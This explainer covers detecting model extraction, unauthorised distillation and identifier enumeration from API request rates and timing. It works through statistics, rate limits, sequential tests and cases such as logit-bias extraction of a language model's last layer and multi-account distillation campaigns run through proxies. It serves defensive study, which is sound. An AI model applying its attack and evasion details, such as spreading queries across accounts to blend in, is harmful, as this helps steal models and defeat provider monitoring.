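# Detecting model extraction and enumeration from the rate and timing of queries

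## What does a query-rate detector measure?

Companies that run AI models usually sell access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. The customer never receives the model, but someone who collects enough outputs can use them to train a copy. Similarly, if an online service responds differently to real account names or voucher codes than to made-up ones, someone can compile a list of the real ones by trying many candidates. Both activities take a lot of requests, and the provider logs each one. Query-rate detection means searching that log for accounts that send requests faster, or at more unusual intervals, than the provider would expect from past traffic.

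A query-rate detector uses little more than the time of each request and the account that sent it. A provider can therefore run it with little computation and without reading anyone's prompts, but it can't distinguish an attacker from a busy customer whose requests have the same timing.

### Extraction, distillation and enumeration

Model extraction means querying a model and using the input and output pairs to copy the model or one of its abilities. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the copy a "substitute model". Suppose a firm sells a program that rates customer reviews as positive or negative, and charges per review. A competitor submits many reviews, stores each one with its rating, trains its own classifier on the pairs and stops paying. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems,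 gives avoiding the fee for each query as a motive. The survey also lists recovering the model's exact parameters, architecture or training data as goals of extraction.

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. Developers do it legitimately, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own large model. It counts as extraction when the owner of the model that produced the outputs has not agreed to it, as when a startup violates a commercial chatbot's terms of service by having it write solutions to thousands of programming problems and training a rival model on them. Query timing doesn't reveal whether the owner agreed, because licensed and unlicensed distillers can produce identical logs.

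Enumeration is trying many candidate identifiers or inputs to learn which exist or are valid. It need not involve an AI model. For example, if a shop sells gift cards with six-digit codes, a script can submit 000000, 000001 and so on, and keep the codes that the shop accepts.

All of this takes volume because each reply gives away so little. A rating that can only be "positive" or "negative" carries at most one bit of information, and the copyist needs ratings from all over the range of possible reviews. Attackers do economise, by choosing the inputs that will tell them most. But even the very efficient trick of solving equations for the parameters of a simple linear model takes one to four queries per parameter, according to Zhao and colleagues, and it transfers poorly to deep neural networks. For the gift cards the arithmetic is plainer still: if 1,000 of the million possible codes are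 valid, a guesser finds one in every thousand tries on average. (Some extraction methods work from a chip's electromagnetic emissions or memory timing instead of the model's answers. A request log is the wrong place to look for those.)

### A ten-line log

Here are five minutes of traffic from two accounts. The endpoint is the function that the request calls.

| Time | Account | Endpoint | Result |
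|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:05 | A | classify | ok |
| 09:00:10 | B | chat | ok |
| 09:00:14 | B | chat | error |
| 09:00:22 | B | chat | ok |
| 09:01:05 | A | classify | ok |
| 09:02:04 | A | classify | ok |
| 09:03:06 | A | classify | ok |
| 09:04:02 | B | chat | ok |
| 09:04:05 | A | classify | ok |
| 09:04:10 | B | chat | ok |

Real logs contain more than these four columns. *Input threats*, a chapter of an AI security guide from the non-profit foundation OWASP, suggests recording session identifiers, the model version, execution times and the content of inputs and outputs, as far as privacy law allows. The four columns are enough for a rate detector, and most of the work needs only the first two.

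One way to read the log is to count the requests in each time window. With one-minute windows starting at 09:00:00, account A has counts of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and account B has 3, 0, 0, 0, 2. Both average one request per window. With a single five-minute window, both accounts would have a count of five and be indistinguishable.

The other way is to measure the gaps between consecutive requests from the same account, also called inter-arrival times. A's gaps are 60, 59, 62 and 59 seconds, and B's are 4, 8, 220 and 8. Each set adds up to 240 seconds, so the mean gap is 60 seconds for both accounts, and the average again doesn't show the difference between them.

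The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, distinguishes A from B. A's gaps differ from the mean of 60 seconds by 0, −1, 2 and −1. The squares of these average 1.5, the square root is about 1.2 seconds, and dividing by 60 gives a CV of 0.02. B's gaps differ from 60 by −56, −52, 160 and −52. The squares average 8,536, the square root is 92.4 seconds, and the CV is 1.54. A looks like a program on a timer, while B looks like a person who asked a few quick questions, paused and came back, though a program with a deliberate pause would look that way too.

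Four gaps are very few for this purpose. The CV of *n* gaps computed this way cannot exceed the square root of *n* − 1, so B could not have scored above 1.73 however erratic its behaviour.

The result also depends heavily on what the provider treats as one account. Suppose A and B share an office internet connection and the provider counts by IP address, so it cannot tell them apart. The merged log has nine gaps (5, 4, 8, 43, 59, 62, 56, 3 and 5 seconds), with a mean of 27.2 seconds and a CV of 0.93, so A's regular timing no longer shows.

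### What random traffic would look like

Whether 1.54 is high, or 0.93 ordinary, depends on a point of comparison. The usual one is the Poisson process, the reference model of random arrivals, in which requests come independently of each other at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ requests per minute, the probability of exactly *k* requests in a window of *t* minutes is

P(k) = e^(−λt) · (λt)^k / k!

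The mean and variance of this distribution are both λt. This makes the model useful because the average alone determines how much scatter to expect. An account that averages 100 requests an hour should have a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 100), so an hour with 130 requests is three standard deviations above the mean. At an average of one request per minute, about 37% of minutes would have no requests, 37% would have one, 18% two, 6% three, and a little under 2% four or more.

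The gaps follow from the same formula. A gap longer than *s* minutes means that no request arrived for *s* minutes, so setting *k* to zero gives

P(gap > s) = e^(−λs)

The times between queries in a Poisson process follow an exponential distribution. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ, so their ratio, the coefficient of variation (CV), is 1. The CV is lower for traffic that is more regular than random and higher for traffic that comes in bursts. Query counts that vary more than those of a Poisson process are called overdispersed.

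Account A's requests clearly don't follow a Poisson process. Account B's one-minute counts have a variance of 1.6 against a mean of 1, but five requests placed at random in five minutes would produce counts at least that uneven about one time in ten. The gaps between B's requests are much harder to attribute to chance, because one gap out of four would fill eleven-twelfths of the total time only about once in 430 tries. This doesn't make B suspicious, since ordinary traffic tends to be burstier than a Poisson process. The Poisson model is therefore useful as a reference point for measuring burstiness, but it describes a normal customer poorly.

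### From a statistic to an alarm

A simple detector counts the requests from each API key in each minute. The expected count is one, and at four or more the detector raises an alarm and adds the key to a list for an analyst. It has every part such a system needs: a unit of counting (the key), a window (the minute), a statistic (the count), a baseline (one per minute), a threshold (four) and a response (the list).

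OWASP recommends tracking queries by user identity, API key or session, with an IP address or device fingerprint as a fallback where identity is missing or unreliable. It also recommends tracking the total across all users, since an attacker can divide the work among many accounts. A fixed one-minute window that starts on the minute splits a burst from 09:00:50 to 09:01:10 between two counts, while a sliding window covers the last sixty seconds and catches the whole burst. A detector can also use the coefficient of variation (CV) instead of the count. Responses can range from logging the event to slowing the account down, adding noise to the outputs it receives, or suspending it. OWASP warns that heavy-handed responses to false alarms disrupt legitimate use.

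The baseline is probably the hardest part to get right. Providers can build one from their records of how customers normally behave. But the Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* points out that a baseline may not capture the diversity of legitimate use, and that a skilled attacker may shape traffic to blend in with it.

A rate limit is much cruder because it sets one cap for everyone, say 60 requests a minute. The provider refuses or delays any requests over the cap. OWASP treats rate limiting as a separate control from monitoring. It mainly slows attacks down, which gives the provider time to notice them. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days.

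Anomaly detection compares an account's activity with what is normal for that account. A customer who usually sends 20 requests a day might one afternoon send 20 a minute for an hour. That is 1,200 requests, two months' worth at the usual pace, but the rate never exceeds a third of the cap. A billing system that sends 55 a minute every working day is close to the cap, but its activity is normal. Only a comparison with each account's own history separates these cases. A new account has no history, so the provider must use a baseline from accounts that seem similar. In practice, rate limiting and anomaly detection inform each other, and OWASP recommends logging every breach of a rate limit as a possible incident.

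### Three ways to score a detector

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, and 10 of them are extracting the model. The detector flags 8 of the 10 and 100 of the 9,990 harmless accounts.

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless accounts that raise an alarm: 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks: 8 out of 108, or about 7%.

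People often confuse the false-alarm rate with precision. The Alan Turing Institute says "false positive rates" in anomaly detection are often 20 to 40%, but it doesn't cite a study or define the term. If the term means the share of harmless accounts that get flagged, this provider would face between 2,000 and 4,000 false alarms. It could also mean the share of alarms that are mistaken. Precision would then be 60 to 80%, which most security teams would welcome.

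A false-alarm rate should also be stated per unit of time. The one-minute detector with a threshold of four would go off in about 1.9% of minutes on perfectly random traffic averaging one request a minute. Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, that is about 27 false alarms for each such account, and the chance of at least one in any given hour is roughly two in three.

### Where MITRE and OWASP place these attacks

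Security teams use shared catalogues so that an alarm at one company means the same thing at another. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. ATLAS lists extraction as AML.T0024.002, under AML.T0024, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, together with two attacks on the privacy of training data: working out whether a particular record was in the data, and reconstructing the data from outputs. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project, so it is best to cite a technique number with its date.

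OWASP's lists use different names for model extraction. Its AI security guide calls it "model exfiltration". In 2025, its Top 10 for applications built on large language models covered it in the tenth entry. That entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), lists "Model Extraction via API" and "Functional Model Replication", which amounts to unauthorised distillation. The current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3, moves unbounded consumption up to sixth place. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now centres on requests that cost the attacker almost nothing and the provider a lot, and limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. This supports counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, as well as requests.

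An older OWASP list of 21 automated threats to web applications includes enumeration under more than one name. F5's *Bots, Fraud, and the OWASP Automated Threats Project (Overview)* defines OAT-002, Token Cracking, as the mass enumeration of coupon numbers, voucher codes and the like ("token" here does not mean a word fragment). OWASP's *OAT-007 Credential Cracking* covers trying different values to find valid logins.

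A rate detector will also encounter what MITRE ATLAS calls *Excessive Queries* (AML.T0034.000), floods of otherwise normal requests that an attacker sends to overload a service or run up its costs. Such a flood can have the same per-minute query counts as a fast extraction campaign, so an analyst would have to look at the requests themselves to decide which ATLAS entry applies.

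## How many queries does copying a model take, and how fast do they arrive?

Suppose an attacker needs N queries in total and divides them evenly among K accounts over T days. Then

requests per account per day = N / (K × T)

A detector that examines accounts one at a time can use only each account's query rate, so it can miss a huge campaign while catching a small one. If one account sends a million queries in ten days, it averages 100,000 a day, or more than one a second. If 1,000 accounts split the same million queries evenly over 100 days, each sends ten a day, which is as many as a student might send while doing an evening's homework.

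The attacker and the provider each have some control over these terms. N depends on what the attacker wants to copy and on how much each reply reveals, so a provider can raise N by returning less information. The attacker raises K by opening, buying or stealing accounts, and the provider lowers it with identity checks and bans. The attacker mostly controls T. Waiting has little downside in itself, but a copy loses value as newer models come out, and a company that wants the data for its next product has a deadline.

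The provider can also cap each account at r requests a day. An attacker would then need at least N / (r × T) accounts to send N queries in T days. With a cap of 100 requests a day, sending a million queries in 30 days would take at least 334 accounts.

Researchers call N the query budget. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. An attacker with 5,000 good maths problems might send each one to the model four times and keep the best answers. The data budget is then 5,000 and the query budget is 20,000, and a rate detector counts all 20,000 queries. Libon and colleagues say the query budget depends on the attacker's money, on the provider's quotas, rate limits and monitoring, and on how well the attacker can get around them.

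### Budgets for copying classifiers

The early budgets were tiny. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models that they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's. One kind of target was logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability p. With d input features, it has d weights (w) and one constant (β), and

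ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker knows the input x and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. The method also works on models with more than two classes, such as a digit recogniser on Amazon, which took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy. The longest of the four attacks on the two services, against a BigML decision tree, took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes.

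The attacks sent nine or ten queries a second to Amazon and about two to BigML, depending largely on how quickly each service answered. The digit attack took little more than a minute, so a provider that checked its query counts every hour would have found out too late, even though one account sending ten requests a second ought to be easy to notice.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried returning only the class label, without the probability, as a countermeasure. Their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times more queries. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, a 2026 paper on defences, credits their work with first formalising the problem and treats the attacks that followed as the technical basis of today's "multi-account distillation threat".

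For image classifiers, the number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the attacker has suitable images to send. In the Knockoff Nets attack, the attacker sends publicly available images and trains a copy on the answers. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that copying a real image service this way cost about $30 in queries. *HODA* (2021), which tests a detector against Knockoff Nets and two other attacks, gives the attacker 50,000 queries.

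An attacker without suitable pictures can train a second network to generate them. That network learns which pictures are informative by querying the target, so the attack takes far more queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) allows 2 million queries for a classifier of house-number photographs and 20 million for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes anything up to 2 million queries as a limited budget. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that such attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. A detector is therefore most likely to catch the attackers who know least about the target's data.

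### Budgets for language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried to extract only the last layer of several OpenAI models, rather than a working copy. This layer turns an internal list of h numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because each set of scores is computed from only h numbers, an attacker who collects sets from more than h prompts finds that the later ones are weighted sums of the earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this happens gives h, which is a clue to the model's size. The same data also give the layer's weights, up to a linear transformation.

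The attack needed many queries because the API revealed only the five highest scores at a time. The attacker could use a setting called logit bias to push chosen tokens into the top five, but a reference token took one of the five places. In the basic version of the attack, each query therefore gave four new scores, and a full set of 100,000 took 25,000 queries.

These queries were only a few tokens long, so each cost very little. Recovering the whole layer of a small model called ada took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4. At one query a second, 20 million queries take 231 days, so a limit at that rate would have been a much bigger obstacle than the price. Carlini and colleagues estimated that one version of GPT-3.5 would take fewer than 400 million queries and $8,000, but they did not carry out that attack in full. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the method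 or make it more expensive.

Most people who copy a language model want its abilities rather than its exact weights. They can get some of these abilities with far fewer queries, because each reply may contain hundreds of words of worked examples. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained Meta's LLaMA model on them. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) reports that the data cost less than $500. The researchers had the model write 20 instructions at once, according to the project's documentation, tatsu-lab's *stanford alpaca*. If every request had produced 20 usable examples, 2,600 requests would have been enough, and one account could send those in a day at about two a minute. This is another reason to count tokens as well as requests.

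Researchers still use query counts in this range. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare six ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter one. They use 1,000 queries as standard and also test some of the attacks with 100 and 10,000.

A budget of 10,000 queries is easy to hide, because spread over 100 accounts and 30 days it comes to about three per account per day. The companies accused in the next part allegedly sent from 15 to about 15,000 times as many queries in total. They presumably wanted to improve large commercial models at many tasks, while the benchmark measures what a small model learns from a fixed pool of questions.

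### The campaigns of 2026

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 12, 2026) describes the smallest of the recent cases, a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's model Gemini. The prompts were meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which it normally shows only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the attacker wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time.

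Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say how many accounts sent the prompts or over what period, so we can't compute a rate. Sending 100,000 prompts from one account in one day would average more than one a second, while sending them from 1,000 accounts over 30 days would average about three a day per account. Google also doesn't say whether timing helped it detect the activity.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Together they allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, over an unstated number of days. Moonshot allegedly used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means between 100 and 999, its average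 was much higher, between 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges per account.

The companies reached Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, through proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The request count a provider sees for such an account therefore includes other customers' requests as well as the attacker's.

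In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much larger total of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Either the campaign grew sharply after June 5, or Anthropic later attributed more of the traffic to Alibaba.

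The September publication also gives enough detail to calculate a daily rate for several campaigns. The last two columns of this table are calculations that treat each exchange as one request and assume the attacker spread the requests evenly over the accounts and around the clock.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Per account per day | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | 1 | over 3,500 | about 860 | 100 seconds |
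| Zhipu, reasoning pipeline | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | about 280 | 5 minutes |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million | 45 | almost 25,000 | about 26 | 56 minutes |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 | over 1,500 | about 13 | 1.8 hours |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | about 6 | 4.3 hours |

A fixed rate limit would not have stopped any of this. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account made about 860 requests, only 1% of what a cap of 60 a minute would allow. That would be a lot for someone chatting with Claude, but not for a company whose software runs on Claude, and six a day would be hard to call unusual for any customer.

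The Moonshot figure is low for another reason. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, which sells access to its own Kimi models, silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges as training data. Real people and their software generated these requests, so the gaps between requests probably looked natural too. Xiaomi allegedly did something similar, replaying saved conversations to Claude to produce training data.

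### How far to trust the averages

The real rates could have been quite different from these averages. If a tenth of Xiaomi's 1,500 accounts had sent 90% of its 20,000 requests a day, those 150 accounts would have sent 120 a day each, and the rest between one and two. A detector that caught only the busy accounts would then still have stopped most of the requests.

The table uses the total number of accounts in each campaign, but the rate per account on a given day depends on how many are active. If each of Xiaomi's accounts had lasted only five of the 20 days before it was banned, about 375 would have been active at a time, and each would have sent 53 requests a day instead of 13. Bans raise the rate of the surviving accounts unless the attacker replaces the lost ones or slows down.

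The measured rate also depends on which requests the provider attributes to the campaign. Anthropic counted the 770,609 exchanges in the table in one part of an operation by Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai. That part cleaned up records of Claude's reasoning for use in training. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. If all of them came through the same 273 accounts, the rate was about 1,100 per account per day, about four times the figure in the table.

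Anthropic reports over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days in July, or about 860,000 a day, but doesn't give the number of accounts. DeepSeek would have needed about 1,000 accounts at the per-account rate of Alibaba's busiest day, or about 65,000 at Xiaomi's rate.

Some copying involves no extra queries. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The people who sent those requests wanted the answers for their own purposes, so their request rates would look normal. Campaigns well below the sizes in the table can also be useful. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges.

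All the figures for Claude come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said the allegations were meant to hold back Chinese technology and that distillation is common across the industry. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published.

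China's Ministry of Commerce responded similarly in September, after several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. It called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes scepticism in the United States too, with commentators pointing out that Anthropic had itself faced lawsuits over how it collected training data. These objections are mostly about Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, and they give no reason to think the request counts are too high or too low.

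### Spikes and new releases

A sudden change in traffic can also reveal a campaign. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A count of each account's total requests could have missed this. If an account sends 100 requests a day to the old model and then switches half of them to the new one, its total is still 100. The provider would see the change only if it counted requests to each model separately, since the new model's count would go from zero to 50 overnight.

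Honest customers also rush to new releases. Developers want to see whether the new model is better, and some companies move their products to it on the first day. A jump in queries on release day is therefore weak evidence against any one account. It would be more suspicious if hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts moved the same share of their traffic to the new model within the same hour, although a popular coding tool could cause that pattern by changing its default model.

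Anthropic attributed the campaign to MiniMax based on request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Because the plans came from outside the request log, they could support the attribution independently of the traffic.

Outside events may explain other changes in traffic too. Most of Xiaomi's alleged distillation began just as a free trial of one of its own models was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect conversations to replay. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Someone watching individual accounts would have seen one set of customers disappear and another get busier. The connection is easier to see in total traffic across all accounts, which would fall after the ban and then recover, provided the campaign is large enough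 to stand out from everyone else's traffic.

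## How does enumeration show up in request logs?

Someone guessing gift-card codes is wrong most of the time, while someone copying a model learns something from almost every reply. The wrong guesses can help the provider detect the guessing, because an honest customer usually has a real code and enters few wrong ones.

### The guessing loop

An enumeration program sends a candidate, determines from the service's response whether it was valid (a hit) or not (a miss), and moves on to the next. The difference between the two responses can be subtle. For example, a login page reveals that a username exists if it takes slightly longer to reject a wrong password for that username than for one that doesn't exist.

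If V out of S candidates are valid and the attacker tries them in random order, finding k valid ones takes on average about

k × S / V tries

The gift-card shop from earlier had a million possible codes, 1,000 of them valid. At ten tries a second, finding 50 valid cards would take about 50,000 tries, or 83 minutes, and trying every code would take 28 hours. If the shop added two digits to each code and still had 1,000 valid cards, finding 50 would take 5 million tries, or almost six days.

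Longer codes help only if the valid ones are scattered. Suppose the shop numbers its cards roughly in order, so that all 1,000 fall within a block of 1,250 codes. An attacker who buys a couple of cards can guess where the block is, and then needs about 63 tries to find 50 cards, however many digits the codes have.

Austrian mobile numbers are also easier to enumerate than the size of their number space suggests. Because they vary in length, there are 511 billion possible numbers for about 9 million people, but operators use only certain blocks. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues used known numbers to cut the candidates to 480 million, about a thousandth of the total.

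### Phone numbers on messengers

When someone installs a messaging app, the app uploads the phone numbers in their address book, and the service replies with the ones that have accounts. An attacker can fill an address book with made-up numbers and learn which of them have accounts.

In *All the Numbers are US* (2021), Hagen, Weinert and colleagues enumerated users of three messengers by checking American mobile numbers, of which about 506 million are possible. On WhatsApp, they used 25 accounts, each checking 60,000 numbers a day for 34 days, and found 5 million users among about 50 million numbers. On Signal, they used 100 accounts to check every American mobile number in 25 days and found 2.5 million users.

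Both services limited request rates with a "leaky bucket". Each number checked goes into the bucket, which drains at a steady rate, and the service refuses any request that would make it overflow. Signal's bucket held 50,000 numbers and drained about 200,000 a day. The limit had to be generous because each phone sent its whole address book again at every update. Signal keeps no copy of users' contacts, for privacy, so it couldn't tell whether a phone was sending the same 50,000 numbers again or 50,000 new ones.

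WhatsApp stored contacts, so it could have counted how many different numbers each account had ever checked. It apparently set no limit on that count, since some of the test accounts checked more than 2.8 million numbers. Hagen and colleagues cite a figure of about 250 new contacts a year for professional users, and these accounts checked more new numbers than that every ten minutes.

Telegram was much stricter, allowing each account 5,000 contacts and then only 100 new numbers a day. Twenty accounts checked 100,000 numbers in 20 days. Under those limits, checking all the American numbers in the same time would have taken about 72,000 accounts.

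Hagen and colleagues also proposed a way for Signal to tighten its limit without storing contacts. A phone would rarely check its full address book and would otherwise query only recent changes to the list of registered users. If a share c of that list changes each day, the best setting cuts the number of users an attacker can find by a factor of 1/√c. With 0.1% changing daily, an account that could find 1,000 Signal users a day would find about 32.

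### 63 billion guesses

Facebook, which owns WhatsApp, told Hagen and colleagues that it had improved its detection of this kind of scraping. A few years later, Gegenhuber and colleagues at the University of Vienna tried 63 billion candidate phone numbers from 245 countries and found 3.5 billion accounts. They used five WhatsApp accounts and one university server, and did not try to hide. WhatsApp never blocked the server, though it temporarily banned an account once after the researchers made a mistake.

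Each of the Vienna team's sessions checked about 7,000 phone numbers a second, roughly 10,000 times the rate that Hagen and colleagues had sustained per account over a day. Much of the difference may be because Hagen's team operated the official app, while the Vienna team used an unofficial program that sent requests directly to WhatsApp's servers.

The researchers put 50,000 numbers into each request, so 7,000 numbers a second took only about eight requests a minute per session, well under a cap of 60. A provider that allows batches therefore needs to count the identifiers inside each request.

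The researchers first reported weak rate limits to Meta in September 2024. By early October 2025 they could confirm that new defences worked. WhatsApp now limits how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account. It said the study had "exceeded our intended limits".

### Denmark's population register

Denmark's population register, CPR (2026), announced in October that someone had misused a Danish company's lawful access to search it. Help Net Security's *Data breach at Denmark’s population register exposes 8.8 million people* (2026) reports that the attacker obtained names, addresses and identity numbers for 8.8 million people, about 80% of the records. According to the data protection agency's account in Vesti.bg's *Теч на данни в Дания*, the register reported a very large number of automated lookups meant to identify valid numbers, which makes this a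 case of enumeration.

The company had two employees, but Realtid's *Lösenordet ”123456” orsakar Danmarks största dataläcka någonsin* reports that its access produced over 14 million lookups, apparently between September 10 and 20. That is about 16 a second, and at that rate an alarm set at 100,000 lookups a day would have gone off within two hours. The register charges for each search, and its staff noticed the activity only when they were preparing the company's bill, nearly two weeks after it had ended.

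The rates in the table are averages, except for the Vienna study's figure, which is how much one session could do in a day at full speed.

| Case | Candidates tried | Accounts | Candidates per account per day | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, Hagen and colleagues | 100,000 | 20 | 250 | 0.9% |
| WhatsApp, Hagen and colleagues | 50 million | 25 | 60,000 | 9.8% |
| Signal, Hagen and colleagues | 506 million | 100 | 202,000 | 0.5% |
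| Danish register | over 14 million | one company | 1.4 million | 63% |
| WhatsApp, Gegenhuber and colleagues | 63 billion | 5 | 600 million | 5.5% |

### What the identifiers add to the count

Suppose the gift-card shop logs these eight requests from two accounts.

| Time | Account | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:03 | C | 481907 | miss |
| 14:00:05 | D | 203114 | miss |
| 14:00:19 | D | 203115 | miss |
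| 14:00:21 | C | 481970 | hit |
| 14:00:48 | D | 203116 | miss |
| 14:00:52 | C | 481970 | hit |
| 14:01:30 | D | 203117 | miss |
| 14:01:40 | C | 481970 | hit |

Each account sent four requests in under two minutes, so the rate doesn't distinguish them. But C tried two different codes, and D tried four. C missed once, probably by swapping two digits, while D missed every time. D's codes also go up by one each time.

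The number of distinct identifiers is probably the most useful of these signals, because enumeration requires new ones and most ordinary use repeats old ones. WhatsApp said it counts distinct accounts because a strict cap on all queries would also affect people who keep messaging the same contacts. A provider can estimate the number of distinct identifiers without storing them all. One common method is to convert each identifier into a random-looking string of bits and store only the length of the longest run of leading zeros. A run of 20 zeros turns up about once in a million strings, so seeing one suggests around a million distinct identifiers. A repeated identifier gives the same string, so it doesn't change the estimate. Real systems combine many such estimates because a single one is very noisy.

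A provider can also measure how fast the new identifiers arrive. In *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) built a detector based on the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations. A busy server that keeps contacting the same hundred machines would score low.

Sequential order is strong evidence of enumeration. If D were choosing codes at random from a million, the chance that the next code would be one higher is one in a million. The person who claims to have attacked the Danish register said that a bug made the program search for people born in 1877 instead of 1977, which suggests that it worked through birth dates. But an attacker can easily shuffle the list, so a lack of order is weak evidence against enumeration. Legitimate users may also make requests in order, such as an accountant checking a year's invoices.

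### Four misses in a row

In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) worked out how many misses it should take to raise an alarm for network scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses to find machines that respond. Their method is called the threshold random walk.

It compares two explanations for an account's results. Suppose that honest users hit 80% of the time and scanners hit 20% of the time. The score is

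score = P(results if scanner) / P(results if honest)

A miss has probability 0.8 for a scanner and 0.2 for an honest user, so each miss multiplies the score by 4 and each hit divides it by 4. Only the first try of each address counts, so nobody can lower their score by repeating one hit.

The provider chooses a detection rate β and a false-alarm rate α, and the thresholds follow:

upper threshold = β / α

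lower threshold = (1 − β) / (1 − α)

With β at 99% and α at 1%, the upper threshold is 99 and the lower is 1/99. The score starts at 1. Three misses in a row bring it to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, which raises the alarm. Four hits in a row clear the account. Since a hit cancels a miss, the alarm goes off whenever misses outnumber hits by four. For example, an account with the results miss, miss, hit, miss, miss, miss gets scores of 4, 16, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

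Under these assumptions, an honest user has a 1 in 257 chance (about 0.4%) of raising the alarm before being cleared. A scanner that misses 80% of the time tries 6.6 addresses on average before the test ends. Real scanners missed nearly every time, and the test typically caught them after about four addresses.

A score of 256 multiplies the provider's starting odds that an account is a scanner by 256. If one account in 1,000 is a scanner, the odds after four straight misses are still only about 1 to 4, or a probability of about 20%.

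The time between tries doesn't affect the calculation. Four misses spread over a day count as much as four in a second, provided the detector keeps its record of the account for the whole day.

### How well it worked

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories and compared it with two existing programs, Bro and Snort. As set up at the laboratories, Bro raised an alarm when a source had tried 20 distinct addresses, counting only failed attempts for several common services. Snort raised one when a source had tried five addresses within 60 seconds. These are the results for the larger site, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

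| Detector | Known scanners flagged (of 121) | Suspects flagged (of 692) | Harmless machines flagged (of 2,811) | Average addresses tried before a known scanner was flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 121 | 659 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 63 | 28 | 57 | 16.8 |

The random walk's precision was 96%, against 61% for Snort. Bro made no mistakes but found none of the suspects.

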